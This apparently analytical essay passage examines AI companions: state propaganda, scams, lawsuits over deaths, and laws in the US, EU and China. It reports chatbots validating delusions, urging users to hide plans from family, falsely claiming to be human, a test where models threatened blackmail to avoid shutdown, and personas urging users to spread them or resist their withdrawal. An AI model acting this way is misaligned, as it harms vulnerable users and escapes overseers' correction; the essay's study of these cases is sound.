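E-International Relations' *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy* argues that states could also use companions to spread propaganda. A Russian companion might support a user through a divorce while gently presenting the invasion of Ukraine as self-defence against NATO. The user would be slow to see it as a propagandist, and no journalist could monitor what it said.

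The essay's Russian and Chinese companions are hypothetical. Its stronger point is that models from different countries already describe the world differently. When someone asks why the US supports Israel, American models mention shared democratic values, while Chinese models mention America's wish to remain a global hegemon. A user could absorb a slant like this even if no one targeted her. But the difference between answers doesn't show that users' opinions change.

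Deliberate hints may not change users' opinions much either. In Velez and colleagues' field experiment, eight weeks of covert remarks barely moved them. A companion that argued at length would probably persuade more people, but it would be easier to catch because anyone could download the app and ask it about Taiwan.

Propaganda also has to reach people. In the operations OpenAI studied, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seems to explain much of the difference. One user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a programme with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. A state with such a network can reach people who have never downloaded a companion app. A new companion app would first have to win users from ChatGPT and Gemini, which most American companion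 users prefer.

China's government seems to see companions as a risk at home. *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that regulators gave companies until 15 July to curb features that foster emotional dependency, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed or restructured their companion features. FDD sees this partly as recognition that companions are more than consumer products. The restrictions are evidence that officials worry about companions' influence, but not that any state has exploited that influence.

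Guillory and colleagues divide this kind of influence into six stages, from entering someone's daily routine, through winning trust and stirring up emotion, to getting the person to act. Good evidence supports some of the early stages, such as growing attachment, but nobody has shown that an attacker can use a companion to take people through all six.

### Ranking the routes by evidence

The evidence is strongest for bonds built under a false identity, perhaps partly because victims of fraud eventually discover that their savings are gone. A user whose companion passed her secrets to a foreign intelligence service might never find out, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence against spying than it would be against fraud.

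| Evidence | Route | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Scammers use AI to help build false romances | Insiders' accounts, networks that OpenAI disrupted, complaints to the FBI |
| Observed, by one side's account | A state lures soldiers with AI-generated women | SBU figures that Mukhina reports |
| Observed at first contact only | A scammer's chatbot flirts with victims | Date Bait |
| Demonstrated in a small study | An AI that poses as a person builds trust by itself | The week-long experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* |
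| Demonstrated in a study | A chatbot built to pry draws out personal details | Zhan and colleagues' experiment |
| Demonstrated on a general assistant | An attacker plants false memories | Rehberger's test of ChatGPT |
| Only proposed | An attacker steals, buys or counterfeits a companion to exploit its users | No known case |
| Only proposed | A state runs a companion to spy or spread propaganda | No known case |

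## When the model misuses trust without being told to

An AI companion can lead a trusting user into harm even if no operator, scammer or spy has told it to. Families have sued Character.AI, Google and OpenAI over suicides, a killing and several episodes of delusion. In some of the conversations they describe, the chatbot seems to have been trying to get something from its user. Whether it had such a goal matters in practice, because a company would correct a bad training signal very differently from a model with plans.

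### Three explanations that look alike

The simplest explanation is training. A model that has learned to please people may keep agreeing with someone who is deluded or suicidal.

A model's persona can also drift. A language model can write as almost any character, and training only makes a helpful assistant its default character. It bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so weeks of talk about romance or conspiracies can pull it towards whichever character fits that story.

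Finally, a model might pursue an aim of its own, such as staying in use, and use the user's trust to achieve it. A model has an aim in this sense, whether or not it is conscious, if it steers towards the same result in many different situations and adjusts when something gets in the way.

| Explanation | When harmful replies should appear | What should stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards agreement | In short chats as well as long ones, in whichever direction the user leans | Changing what training rewards |
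| The persona drifts | Increasingly as a conversation goes on | Starting a new conversation |
| The model has its own aim | Whenever they serve the aim, even if the user resists | Hard to say, since the model might behave well only while someone tests it |

The most informative test would vary what users want. Suppose the woman who lost her job asks her companion whether to tell her husband. A model that had learned to agree would support whichever choice she was leaning towards, while one that aimed to keep her to itself would discourage her from telling him even if she was eager to. A single transcript can't distinguish these two models because it shows only one set of wishes.

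There is good evidence that training can cause the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied similar ratings for Anthropic's Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could distort their beliefs, moral judgements or actions. The researchers also tested an Anthropic preference model, a program that scores replies during training by predicting which ones people would prefer. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and selected those that the preference model scored highest.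 This didn't much change how common harmful replies were. On these prompts, the preference model therefore didn't seem to cause the problem or correct it.

The evidence that models drift from their usual assistant character comes mostly from the laboratory. In "The Assistant Axis" (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues compared the internal activations of three open models as they played hundreds of characters, and found a direction in those activations that separates the usual assistant from the other characters. In simulated conversations, coding requests kept the models close to the assistant. Emotional, therapy-like talk and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it, and harmful replies became more likely. Limiting this movement reduced harmful replies. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

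Models can pursue something like an aim in artificial tests. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. The test shows that a model can use a secret as leverage. That is uncomfortable for anyone who confides in one, but there is no public case of a companion blackmailing its user.

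### Jaswant Chail and Replika

The oldest case also has the fullest court findings. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, where he had gone with a loaded crossbow to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on Replika.

According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), Chail told Sarai on 5 December that he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him. When he later asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, it said it did not. He also asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he said he would die the next day. Sarai replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

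Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai, and he told a psychiatrist that being with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive. But a week before his arrest, he suggested that Sarai loved him only because it was programmed to. Sarai answered that it was "a robot through and through," then told him the next day that their love was real. The reminder that he was talking to an AI was true and clear, but it had very little effect.

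But Replika did not give Chail the idea. He joined the app on 2 December, about three weeks after he bought the crossbow. Earlier that year he had applied for police and military jobs, partly to get closer to the royal family. Hilliard found that Chail had thought of the plan before he became psychotic, and that by Christmas he had the delusion that he was speaking to an angel through the chatbot. One psychiatrist thought that Chail's loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Another, who did not think Chail was psychotic, agreed that its supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions.

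Sarai may also have helped to save the Queen's life. On 11 December it had told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and gave himself up. Hilliard accepted this account and sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, to begin in a secure hospital.

The companion encouraged Chail when he talked about his target, but it also responded to his talk of dying by encouraging him to live. It thus both supported the plan and helped to end it. This is hard to reconcile with the companion having an aim of its own, but it is what one would expect of a model that answered each message warmly and agreed with most of them.

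### Two personas made for intimacy

Drift is a poor explanation when the product supplies the character. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, talked on Character.AI with a chatbot that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* before he died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he had become addicted to the app and fallen in love with the character. In her lawsuit, she alleges that the chatbot presented itself as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*.

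According to AEI's account, which draws on the judge's opinion, the chatbot asked him shortly before his death to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love." He asked what it would say if he could come home right now, and it urged him to do so. "Come home" is an ordinary line in a love story, and a model continuing the scene would produce it without any reference to death. A person who loved him and knew he was in trouble would probably have stopped and asked what he meant. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids."

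In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on free speech grounds (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that every claim survived except intentional infliction of emotional distress. The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether Garcia's account was true.

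No court will decide that unless the case reopens. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had rehired the app's founders and licensed its technology, agreed in principle to settle this and several similar cases. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the terms are secret and the filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case (*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, JURIST, 2026).

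Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey, did not know that he was talking to a machine. He had experienced cognitive difficulties since a stroke at 68 (Harrison Dupré, *Man Falls in Love With an AI Chatbot*). He met "Big sis Billie", a persona Meta had developed with the celebrity Kendall Jenner, on Facebook Messenger. It told him repeatedly that it was real, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. It also asked whether to open the door "in a hug or a kiss" (The Daily Beast, *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured to Meeting*). He packed a suitcase, fell while hurrying to catch a train, and died in March 2025.

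Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) is based on chat transcripts that the dead man's family shared, so there is little doubt about what Billie wrote. Meta declined to comment on his death but confirmed that an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages was authentic. Until Reuters asked about it, the rulebook treated romantic role-play as acceptable, even with children. It also did not forbid chatbots to claim to be real or to propose meeting in person. Two people said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers because safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

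There is no sign that anyone told Billie to invite this man to New York. A woman flirting by text might well suggest meeting, so a model that imitates one will sometimes suggest it too. But Meta had made this harmful message likely by choosing the persona and leaving out the rule that would have stopped it.

### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas describes a chatbot that acted as if it wanted to be free. Gavalas, 36, lived in Florida and was going through a divorce. He turned to Google's Gemini for comfort and to talk about video games, according to his family's lawyer, and began speaking to its synthetic voice as his "AI wife".

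His father alleges that Gemini persuaded him that it was a sentient superintelligence, that they were in love, and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it from "digital captivity". It also allegedly told him that federal agents were investigating him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset (ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*). In September 2025 he went to the area around Miami's airport with knives and tactical gear, looking for a humanoid robot and a truck to intercept. The truck never appeared. He killed himself a few days later. International Business Times UK quotes messages from the complaint in which Gemini presented death as a way for them to be together and pressed him harder when he expressed fear or worried about his family.

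O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, reports Google's reply that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. The company, which was still reviewing the claims, said its models generally do well in such conversations but "are not perfect." Google's account and the claims against it could both be true, because a model can give someone a crisis line number and return to the story in its next message, much as Sarai admitted to being a robot and then declared its love.

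If the allegations are accurate, trust gave Gemini great influence over what Gavalas did, and the claim about his father would have discredited someone who could have corrected what Gemini told him. But the mission is weak evidence that Gemini was trying to escape, because the robot and truck did not exist, so the mission could not have succeeded or gained the model anything. Encouraging Gavalas to die would also have deprived it of its only helper. A captive machine that falls in love and recruits a chosen hero is a familiar plot, and a model trained on a vast amount of fiction could readily continue it. Drift and a habit of agreement explain the reported facts better than a plan does. Google could test this by replaying the conversation from different points and checking whether a fresh instance of the model tried to start the same story with other users.

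### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces far more of these cases than any other company. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued it in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son in planning his suicide. OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, who was 83, allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her. Nolan also mentions a graduate student in Texas whom ChatGPT allegedly goaded into ignoring his family before his suicide.

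More suits followed in 2026. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February, allege that GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication and told her to hide it from her doctors (International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026)). The New York Times reviewed 270,000 of her messages with ChatGPT, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *ChatGPT Coached Her Off the Pills, Suit Says* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

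A lawsuit against Google includes similar allegations of secrecy. In November 2026, lawyers for a 13-year-old girl they call Emma sued over Gemini, which she had used on her school laptop. They say that it diagnosed her with several severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide, and coached her to hide her distress from her family (EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026)). By March she was exchanging thousands of messages with it each month.

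A chatbot that tells someone to keep a secret may only be agreeing with them, even if it looks as if it is protecting its position. People who plan to stop a medicine or hurt themselves often don't want others to know, so a chatbot that merely agreed with them would help them hide it. The chat logs could settle whether this is what happened. Agreement is enough to explain the reply if the user raised secrecy first, but it would not explain ChatGPT or Gemini repeatedly proposing secrecy to people who wanted to tell someone.

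On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite ChatGPT's encouragement of suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice, and collection of children's data. The states also present its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*).

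OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or other productive purposes, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. That average is compatible with a small number of teenagers spending several hours a day on it.

A family that sues over a death has to show that the chatbot helped cause it, which is difficult when the person was already ill. The states have an easier task on this point because they are suing mainly over what OpenAI told the public. They also don't need to show that ChatGPT had any aim. If they are right that OpenAI cultivated dependence on purpose, the harm came from the operator, not from an accident of training.

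### How often it happens

Lawsuits can't show how common such conversations are. The best measurement so far comes from Sharma and colleagues, who used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it in one week of December 2025, so that no researcher had to read the chats. They call a user disempowered if her beliefs about reality are false, if her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or if her actions don't fit her values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone really values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

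| What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| A severely vulnerable user, for example in an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Someone who talks to a companion every evening has hundreds of conversations a year, so their risk over that year could be much higher than the per-conversation rates in the table.

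Companion users probably face more risk than the average user. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The potential was also greater when users showed more attachment to Claude. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of actual harm were more common if the user was attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. These are correlations, and unhappiness might lead someone both to grow attached to a chatbot and to take its bad advice.

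The details are more consistent with Claude agreeing with users and drifting over a conversation than with Claude pursuing an aim. When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually validated what they already thought and rarely fabricated anything outright. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". Most users sought this validation and built on it, and in most conversations the distortion grew over time. The pattern was steadier when people wanted moral verdicts or scripts for private messages, as they came back for one answer after another.

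Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me." People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them, and gave their conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The people a chatbot misleads most thoroughly are therefore unlikely to complain.

The study has important limits. Anthropic was studying its own product, and other companies' models and users may differ a lot. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they missed any harm that a user recognised later or never mentioned to Claude. The classifier also made mistakes, though over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the potential for disempowerment increased during 2025, most sharply around June. The researchers could not tell whether the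 models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. About 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15%, or 1.2 million, showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The estimates don't measure how many of these people got worse because of ChatGPT.

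### Users who campaign for a model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the slogan "Keep4o", and within about a day the company said it would bring the model back for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, despite more protests. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, which was probably several hundred thousand people.

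Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the first campaign. Some users had bonded strongly with GPT-4o as a companion, others had built their work around it, and many were angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. Wanting to keep a product one likes is reasonable, and the campaign could have arisen without the model organising it. GPT-4o could write a plea for its own survival simply because a user asked it to write her protest letter.

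Some personas have asked more of their users. "The Rise of Parasitic AI" (2025), a LessWrong forum post by Adele Lopez, describes personas that began to appear widely in the spring of 2025, mostly in GPT-4o. They claimed to have awakened and often talked about spirals and recursion. Their users posted manifestos, campaigned for AI rights, and shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out the same persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez calls these personas parasitic because some users seemed to serve them in ways that harmed their own lives.

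A persona that urges its user to share it could spread the way a chain letter does, because some people comply, even if it has no desire to reproduce. If a thousand users each coax a slightly different character out of a chatbot, the characters that ask to be shared are the ones other people will see. Lopez found her cases in public posts, so she was bound to find personas that users had publicised, and she could not estimate how common such personas were. The conversations also tended to involve people who were already interested in AI consciousness or mysticism. That interest, combined with a model that agrees with its users and drifts, could be enough to produce these personas.

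To show a real aim, the model would have to bring up its own survival with users who had shown no interest in the subject, and keep trying when they moved on. Researchers could test this with simulated users who want help with a recipe or a tax form. If seeds work only on people who paste them in deliberately, the personas depend on their users to spread them.

### Whether attachment can protect a model from correction

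Attachment can make a faulty model harder to remove, even if the model has no aims. Users who are fond of it rate it highly, and the company may then train its successor to be similar. If the company changes or withdraws the model, these users protest or cancel their subscriptions. They may also try to preserve it elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues describe people in romantic relationships with Claude who kept "memory files" so that they could restore the same partner in each new chat.

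Models and personas go through something like natural selection. Those that people love stay in use longer, whatever made people love them, so flattery persists if it is part of the appeal.

The best evidence comes from the six months between GPT-4o's two withdrawals. OpenAI knew in April 2025 that a version of the model had become too flattering, but still restored GPT-4o in August because customers wanted it. Wan's parents say that their daughter was using it when she died, on the day before the final withdrawal. If OpenAI had not restored GPT-4o, she could not have used it on ChatGPT that winter, though its replacement might have given her the same advice. Replika's owner had likewise given existing users their old companions back.

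But attachment only delayed the correction of GPT-4o. OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to listen to paying customers, who complain even when companies discontinue accounting software. Attachment would protect a model more if anyone could download it, because its maker couldn't recall the copies. The protection would be stronger still if the model aimed to survive. Selection can only preserve habits that happen to please people, but a model with that aim could look for users who would defend it and tell each of them whatever was most likely to persuade them.

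### Extreme cases, illness and people who were helped

Lawsuits cover only the worst outcomes among hundreds of millions of users, and some of the users who died would have died anyway. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million Americans use chatbots and die at that rate, about 14,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would have talked to a chatbot in their last weeks.

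This is a good reason not to infer a rate from the lawsuits, or to conclude that chatbots have increased suicide overall. It is a weaker defence in a particular case, because the families have the messages as evidence, not only the fact that someone used ChatGPT and later died. If a chatbot gave a woman with epilepsy a plan for stopping her medication, the sound advice millions of other people got that day doesn't affect whether the plan harmed her.

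Many of these users were also ill or vulnerable before they started using a chatbot. Chail had been planning an attack for months, and Wongbandue had never fully recovered from his stroke. A Californian who sued OpenAI in October 2026 has bipolar disorder and says that ChatGPT worsened delusions he already had (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Emma's lawyers describe her as active and well adjusted before she used Gemini, but that is one side's account.

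Prior illness makes it harder to say how much a chatbot contributed, but it also made trust especially dangerous for these people. Someone who is losing touch with reality needs other people to disagree with him, and he may have stopped confiding in anyone who would. Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in about one in 300 of the conversations they studied, so such users are common enough that companies need to plan for them.

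Other people say that a companion kept them alive. In 2024 Bethanie Maples and colleagues reported a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a group that was lonelier than most students. Thirty of them (3%) said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Their accounts deserve as much weight as those of users who say a chatbot harmed them. Chail's case also shows that a companion's words can stop someone at the last moment.

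The survey had no comparison group, so some of the 30 might have recovered without Replika. Its sample was also skewed in the opposite direction from the lawsuits, because Maples and colleagues could question only living people who had used the app for some time. This left out anyone who had died or who had quit because the app was making things worse.

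## Which safeguards address which kind of exploitation

Most new laws on AI companions protect children, and only operators have much reason to obey them, so the laws do little for adults and almost nothing against scammers. The most familiar safeguard, a reminder that the companion is an AI, is among the weakest.

### The law in December 2026

New York's companion law has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal users and refer them to a crisis service, and to tell all users that they are not talking to a human. California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), also requires a suicide protocol. Most of its duties began on 1 January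 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. From July 2027, it also requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

California and New York both passed stricter laws for minors in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's on 10 September, with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a ban on "unsafe" companion features on 28 October (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

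Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to one that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether distorting the person's behaviour is the objective or only the effect, so an operator may be liable for a result it didn't intend. A ban that covered only deliberate manipulation by AI companions would miss most of the manipulation that a model does without its operator intending it.

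China's rules cover services that offer sustained, human-like emotional interaction (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026). Companies must file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). For minors, the rules also forbid content that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotions (Xinhua, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026).

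| Rule | Applies from | Whom it protects | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Everyone | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | All users | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
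| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | All users, with stricter rules for minors | Large companies removed or restructured companion features |
| New York's ban on unsafe features | 1 January 2027 | Minors, and anyone whose age the operator has not checked | Up to $25,000 per violation, and destruction of data |
| Adam's Law | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Minors | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, or $15,000 for an intentional one |

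The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into AI companions on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, test for harm to children and use what people tell their chatbots. The FTC can study an industry this way without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

Italy went further in April 2025, when its data protection authority fined Replika's owner, Luka, €5 million. The authority found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data and had no working age check, although the company said it excluded minors. It also found fault with the age checks Luka added later. The decision left open whether an operator may cultivate users' attachment.

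### Which chatbots count

Most adult companion use happens on general chatbots, which New York's 2025 law might not cover. The law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and OpenAI could argue that this describes ChatGPT. SB 243 covers any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs and exempts only those used solely for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that ChatGPT isn't covered.

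New York's new law is broader still. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. Tools for customer service or research are exempt only if they can't talk about anything else.

The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that an earlier version of the bill was too broad because it covered homework tutors, coding assistants and shopping assistants, none of which pose the harms the bill is meant to address. The final exemptions answer part of that objection, but a narrower law would have to distinguish companions from assistants, a distinction users don't make.

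### Reminders that the companion is an AI

A reminder that a companion is an AI can only correct the belief that it is a person, which few users hold. Almost everyone who talked to Jones and colleagues' chatbot knew it was a chatbot, yet people still accepted most of what it told them. Chail's companion said it was a robot, and Google says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI. People seem to trust companions because they feel understood and because the answers sound convincing, and a reminder doesn't change either of these.

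New York requires a notice that the companion is an AI when a conversation begins, though no more than once a day, and then every three hours if the conversation continues (New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025)). Few conversations last that long. Someone who talks to her companion for twenty minutes, ten times a day, might see the notice only once that day. The EU's rule and California's general rule don't require a notice where it is already clear that the user is talking to an AI.

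Reminders that a companion is an AI matter more for the few users who believe it is human. Thongbue Wongbandue set out to meet a chatbot persona he thought was a real woman. According to Reuters, the chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the persona's first few texts pushed it off the screen. A notice that stayed in view, together with a rule against claiming to be human, might have helped him more than a notice repeated at long intervals. Victims of romance scams need reminders most, but scammers won't send them.

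Reminding users that a companion is software can also hurt them. One man in Nguyen and colleagues' collection told his Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it replied by asking his name. He demanded that it pretend to be human for once. He already knew it was software, and he was upset because it no longer responded to what he said. A reminder at that moment would have told him nothing new and might have made him feel worse.

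Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It replaces SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the notice every three hours, with its own. It sets no date for deleting the old duties, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, as most California laws do, but the new duties do not start until 1 July. Between those dates, California would not require operators to give minors any more reminders than adults.

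### Labels on sponsored content

Labels let users know that someone paid for a recommendation. They constrain only the operator, and not by much, since more than half of the shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment chose a sponsored book even with labels and a warning. Undisclosed advertising may already break the general US ban on deceptive business practices. Adam's Law also explicitly requires operators to label any advertisement they show a child.

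The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures against advertising in the chat that breaks its rules, but this requirement doesn't cover recommendations the user explicitly asks for. Salvi and colleagues tested this kind of recommendation, and their chatbot may have steered people partly by underselling the other books. A companion could do the same to a teenager who asks which headphones to buy. A paid recommendation should still need a label, but the label wouldn't reveal what the companion left out about the other brands.

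Requiring a neutral description of every product would address the steering more directly than a label, but it would be harder to enforce. An inspector can see a label in one screenshot but would need many conversations to detect bias. Salvi and colleagues' experiment could serve as a model for testing for that bias.

### Easy exit and bans on manipulative retention

An operator can instruct or train a companion to accept a goodbye. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit, Flourish made no attempt to stop users from leaving, which shows that this is possible. Compliance would be fairly easy to check. A regulator could repeat the audit by using a script to send a few hundred goodbyes and then reading the replies.

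Under Adam's Law, operators must take reasonable measures to stop companions from discouraging breaks, or from asking children for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". They must also stop companions from encouraging children to hide their use or keep health and safety concerns from suitable adults. New York bans emotional appeals and encouraging users to keep secrets or isolate themselves. These rules would cover a companion that begs a teenager not to leave, whether its operator wrote the line or the model learned it in training.

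They are less likely to cover the hook, which keeps people in the conversation by making them curious about something the companion has yet to say. Lawyers could dispute whether that counts as discouraging a break. New York also bans outputs that put engagement ahead of a companion's safety guardrails, but harmless suspense may not override any guardrail.

Adults have much weaker protection. The EU's ban requires significant harm, which would include losing one's savings but not staying for another 80 seconds. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on the list, even though it may be what makes a companion's plea hard to refuse. The eight US states suing OpenAI are relying on consumer protection law, which also covers adults, so their cases may settle how far existing law restricts these tactics.

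### Limits on advertising and on the use of confidences

A ban on using what a user confides removes the operator's reason to pry and, unlike a label, doesn't depend on the user noticing anything. Adam's Law forbids operators to sell personal information from a child's chats or use it to target advertising at the child. They may use it only to provide what the child asked for, keep the service safe or comply with the law. An advertisement can still reflect an interest in a product that the child expressed in the same session, such as guitars, but the operator may not build a profile from that interest.

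New York bars companions from using anything about a minor's health, well-being or personal life that they learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This does much to prevent a companion from exploiting old secrets, but it also prevents the companion from using them to help. If a girl said on Monday that she wanted to die, the companion might have to treat her on Tuesday as though she hadn't. California's less restrictive Adam's Law turns memory off by default for minors, but doesn't count information needed for the child's safety as memory.

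Turning memory off will probably do more to protect privacy than to prevent attachment, since in Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory made little difference to how people felt about the model.

Data limits are also the only safeguard here that clearly hampers outside attackers, because nobody can steal a conversation that the operator has deleted. But Adam's Law requires operators to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years in the most sensitive cases, once they have warned a parent that a child is at risk or know that a child has died or been seriously harmed by self-injury after using a companion. Families who sue will need those records, but a blackmailer would also want them, and small companion companies have a poor history of keeping such data safe.

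Neither state adds comparable protections for adults. Meta, for example, can still use most adults' chats with its AI to choose which ads they see. European data protection law is stricter, as Luka's case shows, and protects adults as well as children.

### Age checks

An age check doesn't prevent any of the tactics itself; it only determines who gets the other protections. California will rely mainly on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, and an operator that doesn't check must give everyone most of the protections for children. New York does not let operators simply take a user's word that they are an adult. Operators must offer a choice of methods, including at least one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and must delete the data after the check, as LaCasse also reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

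The deletion rule matters because an operator that stored a user's passport with their sexual chat logs would make blackmail easier. Age signals can also be wrong, such as when a child uses a parent's tablet.

An accurate age check would still leave out many of the people these products have harmed. Wongbandue was 76, Gavalas was 36 and Bowen Wan was 31. Vulnerability also depends on illness, grief and isolation, which no app store can verify.

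### Less relationship-seeking design

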